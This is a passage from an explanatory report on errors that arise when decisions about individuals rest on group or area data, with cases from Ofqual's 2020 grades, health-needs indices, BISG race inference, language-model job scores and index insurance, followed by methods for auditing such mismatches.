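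Rounding also harmed pupils at the bottom of the grade range. FFT Education Datalab (2020) examined one school's results in a subject that 27 pupils took. None of the school's earlier pupils had failed, but the model's adjustments produced a predicted fail rate of 2.3%. That equals 0.6 of a pupil, which was rounded up to one, so one pupil got a U.

The decision unit here was one pupil's grade in one subject, and the data unit was a school's record in that subject over three years. Unlike the relief programme, the model used rankings to distinguish between members of the group. The school's record determined the set of grades available to share out among them.

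### Ofqual's case and the downgrades

Ofqual had strong reasons to change the teachers' grades. Left unchanged, those grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised pupils with stricter teachers. Universities and employers also had to compare the results with those of other years. Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of pupils more than their grades because research suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades.

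When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of A-level entries had a lower grade than the teachers had given and 2.2% had a higher one, according to the Economics Observatory. About 1,400 results across the UK were at least three grades lower. The teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than the 2019 results, calculated by adding up the gaps at every grade. Any method that held results at the 2019 level would therefore have had to lower roughly every second entry by a grade, so the 39.1% is not an error rate, but the mismatch did affect which pupils were marked down.

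Nobody knows how many grades were wrong, because students didn't sit the exams. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries, the model's grades were within one grade of the actual results for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But the test assumed perfectly accurate rankings, and a student who misses an offer by one grade can lose a university place.

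The exception for small classes created a different unfairness. Pupils in them benefited more from their teachers' generous grading, and small classes were common in some subjects and schools. About 70% of the schools that offered German had a group small enough to use the teachers' grades outright, compared with 8% for psychology. Independent schools, which tend to be small, had the largest rise in grades of A or above. Ofqual had considered lowering other schools' results to compensate, but rejected this because it would have harmed pupils in larger classes.

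Evidence on social background is more mixed. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that grade reductions were similar overall across socio-economic groups, though they were larger for better-off pupils at A and A* and for poorer pupils at lower grades. Even when average reductions are similar across groups, a strong pupil at a school with weak past results can still receive a seriously wrong grade.

On 17 August the government gave way, and each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This removed the downgrades but allowed the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent.

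### The argument for base rates

Defenders of group figures argue that somebody has to decide about each person now, that data about the individual are often missing or biased, and that a group average is better than no information. They conclude that the decision should use the group average until something better is available.

Individual data are often incomplete or inaccurate. The American health centres had screened only 18% of their patients. Men, people without insurance and people below the poverty line were less likely to have been screened, but more likely to report a social risk when they were. A hospital that relied only on its screening records would overlook many of these people. Limburg and colleagues add that area data are cheaper and may be less prone to errors and fraud. In England, the teachers' grades were individual data and were biased upwards.

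But biased data can still contain information. Ofqual considered a formula that would have given teachers' grades some weight in every school: 20% where the harmonic mean group size was 24, and less in larger groups. It rejected the formula because the grades would still have noticeably affected results in fairly large schools. That choice protected the national standard but lost evidence about exceptional classes.

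How much a group average improves on having no information depends on the between-unit share, *s*. Guessing each person's value from their group's average instead of the overall average multiplies the typical error (the root mean squared error) by √(1 − *s*). With a share of 31%, as for science scores and schools in the PISA tests, the error falls by 17%. With a share of 5% it falls by 2.5%, and even at 90% about a third of the error remains. These figures assume that the group average is exact and measures the right thing. For social risks at the health centres, the deprivation indices were no better than having no information.

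Having no information is also rarely the only alternative. Suppose that in the two districts where 20% and 30% of people need help, a visit costs 5 and asking someone whether they need help costs 1, and that everyone answers truthfully. The table shows the net benefit for all 200 people, depending on how much a visit is worth to someone in need.

| Policy | Visit worth 20 | Visit worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
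| Visit nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Visit everybody | 0 | 1,500 |
| Visit only the district with the higher rate | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ask everybody, then visit those in need | 550 | 2,050 |

When a visit is worth 20, using the district rates is better than doing nothing, although the policy misses 20 of the 50 people in need. When a visit is worth 50, using the rates is worse than visiting everybody, because a 20% chance of need already justifies the cost of a visit. The higher the stakes for the person, the more often it is better to treat everybody or to ask. In the first column, using the district rates would be better than asking if each question cost more than 3.25. The case for using base rates is therefore strongest when help is cheap, need is moderate and individual answers are expensive.

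All predictions about people rely on groups, as defenders can point out. Even a forecast from a pupil's own GCSE results assumes that she will do as well as others with similar results. However, groups differ in how much their members vary, and in whether people have any influence over the figure used to judge them. A pupil's GCSE results are her own work, but nothing she did in 2020 could change the grades of the pupils who took the subject before her.

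A week before the A-level results, Ofqual acknowledged in *Fairness in awarding* (2020) that no model could predict how an individual pupil would have done in the exam. It allowed appeals on behalf of very able pupils whose expected results were out of line with their school's history. Only the school could submit such an appeal, and it had to review the whole centre's results before deciding whether to do so.

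## Evaluations that miss the mismatch

Before Robodebt began, Australia's Department of Human Services tested how income averaging would affect total debt. That test could not show how many people would get a demand for money they did not owe. To find such errors, an evaluator has to check individual decisions against facts about the person or other unit each one concerns. Many evaluators instead count areas, compare averages or use reference data with the same fault as the system.

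### Counting areas instead of patients

*Understanding individual health-related social needs in the context of area-level social determinants* (Telzak, Levano and colleagues, 2024) compares patients' reported needs with three deprivation indices for their census tracts. A network of clinics in the Bronx, New York, asked patients about ten kinds of need, including food, housing and transport. Of 45,279 patients, 18.5% reported at least one need. For one of the indices, the Social Deprivation Index, the paper reports a sensitivity of 54% and a positive predictive value of 78%.

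In medicine, sensitivity usually means the share of people with a condition whom a test detects. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition. A doctor would probably take the 78% to mean that more than three in four patients from high-index areas need help.

Both figures count census tracts. The researchers called a tract high-need if at least 19.3% of its screened patients reported a need, and high-risk if its index score was in the top third. The 78% is the share of high-risk tracts that were also high-need. A high-risk tract where 20 of 100 screened patients report a need therefore counts as one correct prediction, although the other 80 reported none.

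The same paper gives the number of patients in each group:

| Index score of the patient's tract | Patients | Reported a need | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13,979 | 1,731 | 12.4% |
| Medium | 17,449 | 3,451 | 19.8% |
| High | 13,851 | 3,214 | 23.2% |

Recalculating the measures for individual patients gives very different results. If a clinic treated every patient from a high-index tract as needing help, it would be right about 3,214 patients and wrong about 10,637. It would also miss 5,182 of the 8,396 patients who need help.

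| Measure | Counting tracts | Counting patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54% | 38% |
| Positive predictive value | 78% | 23% |
| Specificity (share without the condition that the test clears) | 83% | 71% |

A reader who had only the three percentages and assumed equal group sizes would estimate the sensitivity at 42%. The true figure is lower because the middle group is larger than the other two.

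Much of the difference in predictive value comes from the 19.3% cutoff. The published rates imply that about 53% of tracts were high-need, so picking tracts at random would give a predictive value of 53%, compared with 18.5% for picking patients at random. The index improves on chance by 25 percentage points for tracts but by less than 5 for patients. Another of the indices, the Area Deprivation Index, does worse than chance, since only 16.0% of patients in its highest-scoring tracts reported a need.

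Telzak and colleagues discuss their tract figures as if they were about people. They compare the 47% of high-need tracts that the index missed with another study's figure for the share of patients with needs who lived outside disadvantaged areas. Among their own patients, that share is 62%. They also conclude that two of the indices are an "adequate but imperfect" way to predict individual needs in the highest-scoring tracts, where over three quarters of patients reported no needs. Recalculating by patient does strengthen their main recommendation, which is to ask patients directly about their needs.

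Other patient-level results are similar. In a different health system, Brignone, LeJeune and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-reported social determinants of health and area-level social vulnerability* that only about one person in four screened positive even in the highest-risk areas. In the study of health centres in 22 states, the indices did no better than chance for individual patients. Counting tracts would be the right method for a decision about tracts, such as where to open a food bank.

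### Calibration checked on averages

A risk model is well calibrated if 30% of the people it puts at a 30% risk turn out to have the outcome. A model that gives everyone their district's exact rate always passes this test, however much the people in a district differ. Take the earlier example of a disease whose risk depends on both a household's own income and its district's average:

| District | Household incomes | True risks | Model's estimate for each household |
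|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600, 700, 800, 1,500 | 39%, 37%, 35%, 21% | 33% |
| B | 700, 900, 1,200, 1,600 | 35%, 31%, 25%, 17% | 27% |

The true risks average 33% in district A and 27% in district B, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But if a clinic invites every household with an estimated risk of at least 30%, it makes the wrong decision for three of the eight households. It invites the household on 1,500 and leaves out those on 700 and 900 in district B.

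The check passes because the evaluator grouped the households by the same figure that the model used. Grouping them by their own incomes reveals the error. The four poorest households have an average risk of 36.5% and an average estimate of 31.5%. For the four richest, the averages are 23.5% and 28.5%.

Reference data can hide the error completely. Suppose an auditor checks the relief programme's decisions against official income statistics that are also district averages. All eight decisions match these statistics, although three are wrong. A larger sample would not help, because each added household would also be checked against its district's average.

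### Training and test data that share an area

Developers commonly train a model on a random 80% of their records and test it on the rest. If the records contain area-level figures, most areas will have people in both sets. A district's average income, such as 1,147, then works like an identification number. A flexible model can memorise the outcome rate for each number without learning anything about income.

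Suppose 20% of people need help in half of the districts and 30% in the other half, for reasons unrelated to income. On a random split, a model that has memorised each district's rate gets an AUC of about 0.57. In districts it has never seen, it does no better than guessing. If the labels are also district-level figures, the model can score 100% on the random split by memorising each district's label.

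Researchers classified tree species from satellite images using sample plots that each contributed several pixels, so a random split put pixels from the same plot in both the training and test sets. According to *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting* (2025), the F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, was 0.93 with the random split and 0.68 when whole plots were held back. This overlap may not explain the whole drop, because holding back whole plots also left few pixels of rare species such as aspen. Recordings from the same person can cause the same problem. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a study of human movement in which performance fell from 0.91 to 0.66 when the researchers tested on new participants instead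 of new stretches of recording from participants already in the training data.

A random split can also make the wrong model look best. *RainCheck* (2026) tested forecasts of the next day's rain at weather stations in Bangladesh. One model used only the station and the date. On a random split, it explained 19% of the variation in rainfall, and its AUC of 0.889 was higher than that of any model tested on later years, including those that used the previous week's rain. On later years, it explained 8%, and at stations left out of its training data, it did slightly worse than guessing the average. The random split had put other stations' records for the same day in the training data, so the model could in effect look up whether it had rained. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for models of cities, similarly found that random splits often raised scores and could change the ranking of models.

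*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to splitting data, lists two warning signs: a score that falls sharply when the evaluator holds back whole groups, and inputs that identify a record's group. An area average almost always identifies the area, since few areas have exactly the same value.

Holding back whole areas can make a map seem far less accurate than it is within a region that researchers have already sampled, according to work cited in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026). The right test depends on where the system will run. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) tests predictions for random counties, for a whole state and for a whole storm, which correspond to three different uses. An agency that will decide only about people in the districts it trained on can reasonably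 use a random split. Whichever split it uses, the agency will find errors inside districts only if it checks the prediction for each person against that person's own outcome.

### Race inferred from name and address

Auditors who want to know whether a lender treats racial groups equally often have no record of anyone's race. American law generally bars lenders from asking for it, except for mortgages. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe how regulators and companies infer it instead, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The probability that a person belongs to group *r* is:

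$$p_r = \frac{a_r\,b_r}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k}$$

Here *a* is the share of people with the person's surname who belong to the group, *b* is the share of the group who live in the person's area, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White. In a neighbourhood with 4 in every 10,000 Black people and 1 in every 10,000 White people, the probability that a person with this surname is Black is 63%. In a neighbourhood with 1 in every 10,000 Black people and 2 in every 10,000 White people, it is 18%. Everyone with the same surname in the same area is assigned the same probability. If an auditor puts each person in the most likely group, a Black resident with this surname who moves from the first neighbourhood to the second would be recorded as Black before the move and White after it.

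The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives live near one another. It is still fairly accurate, and *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15% on Florida voter records. But a method can classify most people correctly and still give biased results for groups. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, used Florida records that include voters' self-reported race. They assigned each voter the most likely race for their surname, without using the address, and compared turnout in the 2008 election.

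| Group | Accuracy of inferred race | Turnout by reported race | Turnout by inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 74.88% | 73.92% |
| Black | 88% | 71.55% | 71.45% |
| Hispanic | 94% | 62.82% | 63.36% |
| Asian | 99% | 61.00% | 60.69% |
| Other | 96% | 63.84% | 62.13% |

The largest error is in the "Other" group, where accuracy is 96%. The AUC for that group is only 0.52, so the high accuracy probably reflects how few voters belong to it. All the errors are under two percentage points, which may not matter to someone who wants one group's turnout. Auditors, however, look at gaps between groups, and the gap between White and Black turnout falls by about a quarter, from 3.33 points to 2.47.

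Measured gaps shrink because each inferred group contains members of other groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If 20% of those the auditor classes as Black are White, that group's approval rate is 44%. If 10% of those classed as White are Black, that group's rate is 58%. The auditor then reports a gap of 14 points instead of 20. Xin and colleagues prove more generally that in regressions using inferred race, each group's estimated effect is a weighted mixture of the true effects.

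The example assumes that the misclassified applicants are typical of their race, but often they are not, because BISG tends to class minority applicants in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Suppose the lender approves 60% of White applicants everywhere, 60% of Black applicants in affluent areas and 30% in poor areas, and that Black applicants are split evenly between the two areas. The true gap is 15 points. If the auditor classes all Black applicants in affluent areas as White, the measured gap is 30 points.

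Real audits have erred in both directions. Some mortgage studies found that BISG exaggerated disparities. In data on small-business loans, however, BISG gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when race was inferred from photographs (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*).

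An auditor can avoid assigning each applicant a single race by counting someone with a 63% probability of being Black as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a White one. Fisher and colleagues explain that this gives the right answer only if race is unrelated to approval once name and address are known. This is a form of the neighbourhood model of ecological inference, and it assumes no difference in treatment between Black and White applicants with the same surname in the same area.

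Regressing approvals on the probabilities of race estimated from names and addresses is a version of Goodman's regression. It allows approval rates to differ between people of different races who have the same name and address, but requires that approval rates within a racial group do not vary with name or address. Since income affects approval and varies between neighbourhoods, Fisher and colleagues leave out the address and adjust the probabilities for the applicant's income. On partly simulated data based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 10.6 percentage points with weighting and standard probabilities, and 2.2 with their method. Leaving out the address makes estimates less precise, so the method needs large samples.

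Regulators and companies already rely on inferred race. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and a New York insurance circular both anticipate its use. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta uses BISG, with surname and ZIP code, to measure racial differences in who sees advertisements, and assigns a race when the probability passes 50%. An outside reviewer accepted the threshold as best practice, but the paper warns that ignoring errors in the inferred race may understate disparities. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes another system in regular use, which keeps the probabilities instead of assigning a race. The paper acknowledges that BISG's central assumption probably fails in practice.

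Defenders of inference can fairly reply that without it there would often be no audit. A large gap is a good reason to examine a lender's files, but a small one is weak evidence of equal treatment, because misclassification could have hidden a larger gap. Auditors also cannot count on errors averaging out in a large sample. Salerno and colleagues also examined body mass index, which health researchers use as a stand-in for body fat. In a US health survey, replacing a body scan with the index changed the size, and in some cases the direction, of the associations between obesity and age, sex or race.

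Audits can also use outcomes that are assigned to individuals from group-level data. Xin and colleagues had self-reported race for individual voters in North Carolina but insurance premiums only by ZIP code. Racial gaps in such data can reflect where people live, but not differences in premiums within a ZIP code.

### Scores made by language models

Researchers now use language models to rate things that surveys did not ask about, such as how much autonomy a job allows. Often the model rates each occupation, and the researcher gives every worker the rating for theirs. Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?*, split any such score *Z* into a group average and a personal deviation:

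$$Z_i = \bar Z_{g(i)} + \left(Z_i - \bar Z_{g(i)}\right)$$

When everyone in an occupation has the same score, the second term is zero for all of them. The score can show that people in some occupations are more satisfied than people in others, but no model can use it to show whether workers with more autonomy than others in their occupation are more satisfied.

Jiang and colleagues instead had a model estimate a score for each person from their survey record, and proposed a way to validate the results. They used the 2022 China Family Panel Studies, with 6,896 workers in 309 occupations, and chose four characteristics that the survey had measured. For each characteristic, they withheld the worker's answer and compared the model's score with it. These are the correlations for the more detailed of two prompts:

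| Characteristic | All workers | Occupation averages | Deviations within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Foreign-language use | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Weekly hours | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Management duties | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

The model barely distinguishes managers from other members of the same occupation, but an evaluator who checked only occupation averages would conclude that it measures management duties very well. When the researchers gave the model only occupation and basic demographic details, the average correlation within occupations fell from about 0.26 to 0.10.

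They then tested whether the scores led to the same conclusions about job satisfaction as the survey answers. Workers' reports of their weekly hours explained an extra 1.9% of the variation in satisfaction. Personal scores from the better prompt explained 0.9%, and a score based on the occupation's title alone explained 0.01%. Across all four characteristics, the personal scores detected 12 of 14 significant associations between occupations and 6 of 10 within them. No significant result had the opposite sign to the survey's, but the estimated effects were mostly too small. Jiang and colleagues recommend using such scores to find associations worth studying, not to replace asking people.

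In their first version, published two months earlier, the model scored all the characteristics in one request, so a variable withheld for one characteristic still appeared in the material for another. This may have inflated the agreement with the survey, and the researchers reran the study with separate requests. For characteristics that no survey measured, such as autonomy, they could only check whether two prompts gave similar results, which does not show that the results were correct.

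### Routine records and portfolio averages

Organisations often judge a system in use by records they keep for other purposes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for self-driving cars. California required companies to report how often their test cars switched from automated to manual control, and people have used the totals to compare companies. But each total covers a whole year of driving on whatever roads the company chose.

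Suppose company A's cars need a human to take over 0.2 times per 1,000 miles on motorways and 2 times in cities, and company B's cars need it half as often on both. Each company drives 100,000 miles, with A driving 90% of them on motorways and B driving 90% in cities. A reports 38 takeovers and B reports 91, although B's system is better on both types of road. A regulator using these totals to decide whether to allow B's cars in a city would be relying on figures for the wrong mixture of roads.

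Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting such data. It would state the capability they want to judge, the number of miles or users behind each count, the conditions to which the claim applies, and how events enter the record. They make the proposal in a position paper and have not yet tried it in practice. How events enter the record also matters for benefit systems. Most recipients in Robodebt's pilots never made contact, so a count of successful challenges would have missed any wrong debts among them.

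Index insurers often judge their products by loss ratio. Suppose a farmer pays a premium of 10 a year for ten years and receives a payout of 35 in two of them. The loss ratio is 70% whether the payouts came in the two worst drought years or in two years with good harvests.

Aguilar Rocha, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Building Farmer Resilience Through Responsible Insurance*, argue that insurers rarely check which years they paid in. In the Ethiopian locality of Genete, researchers compared the years in which an index would have paid with the years that farmers remembered as bad between 1983 and 2020. Only about half of the payout years matched. The index would have paid nothing in 1991, 1994, 2002 and 2009, which farmers ranked as severe, but would have paid in 2004, 2012, 2016 and 2017, which they did not consider bad. After a serious drought in Zambia in 2022, farmers received about a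 third of their premiums.

The Ethiopian comparison measures the index's errors only roughly. Farmers' memories of the 1980s are uncertain, and farmers judge a year by their harvest, which pests can ruin even when rainfall is normal.

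## How to find and test for a mismatch

Asking farmers to recall bad years is slow, but an evaluator can learn a lot about a system before questioning anyone. An audit can run seven tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. One invented system illustrates all seven.

A benefit agency pays 10,000 households and uses a simple model to choose which ones an officer should check each month. The model flags a household if its rent is over 900, because officials believe nobody on this benefit could afford more without undeclared income. It also flags a household if its recorded wages exceed the wages it declared for that month by more than 200. The decision unit is one household in one month. The audit counts a decision as wrong if the same rules would give a different answer using the household's own rent and wages for that month. It does not test whether a high rent is a good reason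 for suspicion.

### Listing the data unit of every input

For each input, the evaluator first writes down what a single value describes, the period it covers, its source, and the rule that filled it in.

| Input | What one value describes | Period | Source | How it got into the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared wages | One household | One month | Claim form | The claimant typed it |
| Recorded wages | One household | One quarter | Employers' returns | Software divided the quarter's total by three |
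| Rent | A neighbourhood of 2,000 households | One year | Housing survey | A join copied the neighbourhood average to every household |

Only the declared wages match the decision unit. The last column is the hardest to fill in, because the database may describe the rent field only as "monthly rent". The evaluator usually has to read the code that loads the data or ask the person who wrote it. The list omits anything that happened before the data reached the agency, such as the survey office filling gaps in one neighbourhood with figures from the next.

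The *Guidelines on Data Matching in Australian Government Administration* (2014), from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, recommend a similar list for agencies that compare large sets of personal records. An agency should compile a "data dictionary" that gives the level of precision of each field, with "annual income" as one example, and record how it reconciles fields that look alike but differ in meaning. The guidelines are voluntary and do not generally cover matching by tax file number. Under the guidelines, agencies should publish an outline of each matching programme, but the dictionary belongs to a technical report that the regulator sees only on request, so a claimant could not normally look up what a field means.

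### Scanning the records for repeated values

Copied and divided figures often produce recognisable patterns in the data. In the agency's database, the rent column has 10,000 entries but only five different values. Subtracting the neighbourhood average from each rent leaves zero for every household. Jiang and colleagues describe the same pattern in scores that a language model assigns to whole occupations.

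Comparing wages from month to month can reveal divided totals. Recorded wages never change between January and March, but they change between March and April for 65% of working households. Steady pay would stay the same about as often across the end of a quarter as within it, so a large difference suggests that software has spread one figure over three months. Odd amounts are another clue, such as a monthly wage of 433.33, which is probably a third of 1,300.

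Some repeated values are genuine. For example, a council may charge the same rent for every flat in a building. A repeat is therefore only a reason to check where the figure came from.

A clean scan is weak evidence that there is no mismatch. If the software adjusts each neighbourhood average for the floor area of the home, almost every household has a different rent on record, even though all the rents come from five averages. An evaluator who suspects this can divide the rents by floor area and look for repeats again. The scan also misses misaligned boundaries and dates. Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit record would have passed, because every figure in it was a real salary on its actual payday.

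### Predicting the error rate from a small sample

To measure how much rents vary within neighbourhoods, the agency asks 20 randomly chosen households in each neighbourhood for their tenancy agreements. Suppose the rents have a standard deviation of 125 around their neighbourhood's average, which gives a variance within neighbourhoods of 15,625. The five recorded averages have a variance of 29,600, so the between-unit share is 65%, about twice the between-school share for science scores in the PISA tests.

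Applying the formula for the share of people that a cutoff misjudges to each neighbourhood gives a predicted number of errors:

| Neighbourhood | Recorded rent | Decision for all 2,000 households | Share misjudged | Households misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 500 | Not flagged | 0.1% | 1 |
| Brook | 600 | Not flagged | 0.8% | 16 |
| Castle | 700 | Not flagged | 5.5% | 110 |
| Dock | 800 | Not flagged | 21.2% | 424 |
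| Elm | 1,000 | Flagged | 21.2% | 424 |
| All | | | 9.75% | 975 |

About one decision in ten is wrong, even with a high between-unit share. Of the 2,000 flagged households, 424 pay 900 or less, while 551 households that pay more than 900 are not flagged. A sample of 100 gives the standard deviation only to within about 14% either way, so the predicted error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 12%.

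The sample also helps check the recorded averages. The average of 20 rents should normally fall within about 55 of the true average. If the 20 households in Elm pay 850 on average, the recorded average of 1,000 probably describes a different group, such as all tenants in Elm instead of only those on the benefit. If the true average for benefit households in Elm is 850, about two thirds of the flags there are wrong instead of a fifth.

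The prediction assumes that rents follow a bell-shaped curve with the same spread everywhere, and it does not identify which households are misclassified. Even if the predicted error rate is low, the errors can still do harm, because rents change slowly and the same households are likely to be misclassified every month.

### Re-running the rule on other data

If finer data exist, the evaluator can run the same rule on them and calculate the flip rate, the share of decisions that change:

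$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f(z_i) \neq f(z'_i)\right]$$

Here *f* is the rule, *z* is the recorded value for decision *i*, *z*′ is the value from the other data, and the bracket equals 1 when the two decisions differ.

Suppose the survey office also has average rents for blocks of 200 households. One of the ten blocks in Dock averages 950, so all its households are now flagged. One block in Elm averages 850, so all its households lose their flags. The other 48 blocks fall on the same side of 900 as their neighbourhood. Re-running the decisions with block averages changes 400 of 10,000, a flip rate of 4%.

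That is less than half the predicted error rate, because block averages hide differences too. If rents inside a block have a standard deviation of 100, about 69% of households in each of the two blocks are on the same side of 900 as their block's average. Of the 400 new decisions, 276 are right and 124 are wrong. Using the finer data removes a net 152 errors and leaves over 800. A low flip rate means that the two versions usually agree, but they may agree on a wrong decision.

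A high flip rate can also mislead, by making the original map look worse than the alternative. Suppose Dock and Elm lie side by side, and the city's school catchment areas divide them into a northern and a southern half. The northern half averages 880 and the southern half 920. With catchment areas instead of neighbourhoods, the model flags 1,000 more households in Dock and clears 1,000 in Elm, a flip rate of 20%. Only about a quarter of the new decisions are right, so the original map was much better. The 20% flip rate means that the decisions for 2,000 households depend on which official map the agency used.

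The evaluator should choose the alternative maps before seeing any results and limit them to maps the agency might reasonably have used. Someone who searches for a damaging map can usually find one. Huang, for example, could get almost any correlation by regrouping the same 400 units.

Re-running the rule on coarser data is easier, but it cannot replace a test on finer data. Huang proves that when the units of each map fit inside those of the next coarser map, the correlation at any level depends only on that level and the coarser ones. The correlations for neighbourhoods and boroughs therefore contain no information about relations between households inside Dock.

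Two datasets may differ in more than resolution, as they did in the re-simulation of rainfall insurance in Texas. In the invented city, each neighbourhood's figure is exactly the average of its blocks, so the whole 4% comes from resolution.

#### Shifted dates

Dates need the same treatment. Suppose a woman earned 1,200 in January, lost her job and correctly declared no wages for February. The model spreads the 1,200 over the quarter, assigns her 400 for February and flags her. If the agency's quarters ran from February to April, the model would assign her zero for February and not flag her. For systems that use exact payment dates, the evaluator can move the start of each assessment period by a week. This test would have exposed the problem in Johnson's case, because each of her periods would have contained one salary.

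Suppose that employers supply monthly wages for 1,000 households over one quarter, which covers 3,000 decisions. The quarterly figures produced 300 flags under the wages rule. With monthly figures, 200 of those flags disappear and 40 new ones appear. The flip rate is only 240 out of 3,000, or 8%, but two thirds of the original flags were unfounded. When flags are rare, the evaluator should report removed and new flags separately, as a share of flags and of all decisions.

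### Stress-testing with invented values

Often no finer data exist. The evaluator can then generate individual values that average to the known figure and see how many decisions they would change. For each neighbourhood, a program draws 2,000 rents from an assumed distribution and shifts them all by the same amount so that their average matches the recorded one. It then applies the rule to each rent, counts the decisions that differ from those actually made, and repeats this for distributions with different spreads.

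The worst case needs no simulation. Let *c* be the cutoff, *m* the known average, and *L* and *U* the lowest and highest rents that anyone could plausibly pay. The largest share of households that could be on the other side of the cutoff is:

$$\frac{m-L}{c-L}\ \text{ if } m<c, \qquad \frac{U-m}{U-c}\ \text{ if } m>c$$

For example, suppose that rents range from 300 to 2,000. To get as many households in Dock as possible above 900 while keeping the average at 800, five sixths of them must pay just over 900 and the rest 300. The results for the whole city are:

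| Assumed rents inside each neighbourhood | Decisions that would change |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 75 | 4% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 125 | 10% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 175 | 15% |
| Worst case | 65% |

The worst case is unrealistic, but it shows that averages are weak evidence without some knowledge of the spread. The evaluator can take plausible spreads from a similar city, a national survey or the few individual records available. The shape of the distribution also matters. If half the homes in Dock are council flats at 500 and half are private flats at 1,100, the average is still 800, but half the decisions there are wrong instead of the 21% estimated from a bell curve.

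Language models can produce more detailed individual values, but these also need checking. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found synthetic survey answers could match the real averages but vary differently from the real answers. A stress test built on such answers could pass because the invented households are too alike.

The test sometimes gives a firm answer for a single household. The woman who lost her job declared 1,200 for January and nothing afterwards, which adds up to the recorded total for the quarter. Her declarations are consistent with the record, so it cannot justify a flag for February. Another household was on the benefit all quarter and declared no wages, although employers reported 1,200. No matter how the 1,200 was split across the three months, at least one month had 400 or more, which is over the margin of 200. In general, if a household was on the benefit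 for the whole quarter and its recorded total exceeds its declared total by more than 600, it must have gone over the margin in at least one month, though the record cannot show which.

### Checking a random sample against the truth

Only a comparison with the facts about each household can measure the actual error rate. For the rent rule, that means checking the tenancy agreement and the rent paid in the month of the decision. The official survey will not do as reference data, because it is the source of the averages. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs this many cases:

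$$n = \frac{1.96^2\; p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

With an expected rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, *n* is about 384. If the rate turns out to be 25%, the same margin needs about 800 cases. At a 10% rate, a margin of 1 point needs nine times as many cases, or about 3,460. Because that is a large share of 10,000 households, the finite population correction reduces it to about 2,570.

A purely random sample of 384 cases would take about 230 from Ashby, Brook and Castle, where the predicted error rate is only 2%. Taking 175 cases from Dock and Elm, whose averages are close to the cutoff, and 92 from the other three neighbourhoods gives the same 3-point margin of error with 267 cases. The evaluator must then weight the results, because Dock and Elm contain 40% of the households but supply two thirds of the sample. Without weights, the reported error rate would be about 15% instead of 10%.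 Areas with mixed housing, such as council and private flats, also need extra cases. Some cases must still come from areas with low predicted error rates, because the predictions may be wrong.

Agencies often review only the households they flagged, because officers already collect evidence on them. Such a review would find the 424 unfounded flags but none of the 551 households the model missed. People who do not reply also make the error rate uncertain. If a fifth of the sample never answers and 10% of the other decisions are wrong, the true error rate could be between 8% and 28%.

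A sample with no errors does not prove that there are none elsewhere. After 384 correct decisions in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or 80 households. Estimates for small groups are also less precise. The sample would include about 77 households from Dock, enough to estimate the error rate there only to within 9 points.

#### Insurance payouts

*Alignment of Payouts with Farmer Losses* explains how to compare an insurance index with farmers' memories. Researchers did this in Genete, using a method that the Columbia Climate School developed with students. Groups of farmers rank past years from best to worst, and the evaluator converts the ranks into expected payouts, for example 100% for the worst year and 75% for the second worst. The evaluator then calculates the matching rate, which is the share of years in which the index paid as the farmers expected, and the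 average shortfall in years when it paid too little.

The shortfall is more useful than the matching rate. Suppose farmers remember 8 bad years out of 38. If quiet years count as matches, an index that never pays has a matching rate of 79%, but the shortfall shows the problem. A village's ranking describes the group, so it will miss a farmer who lost a crop in a year that was good for everyone else.

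For insurance that pays based on average yields, the records may cover different periods. The guide's example from Karongi, Rwanda, has 8 years of maize yields and 30 years of farmers' memories. The worst year in 8 is less extreme than the worst in 30, so the guide divides each year's rank by the number of years in its record. The worst year of 8 scores 0.125, close to the 0.133 for the fourth-worst of 30.

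### Coding the reasons for overturned decisions

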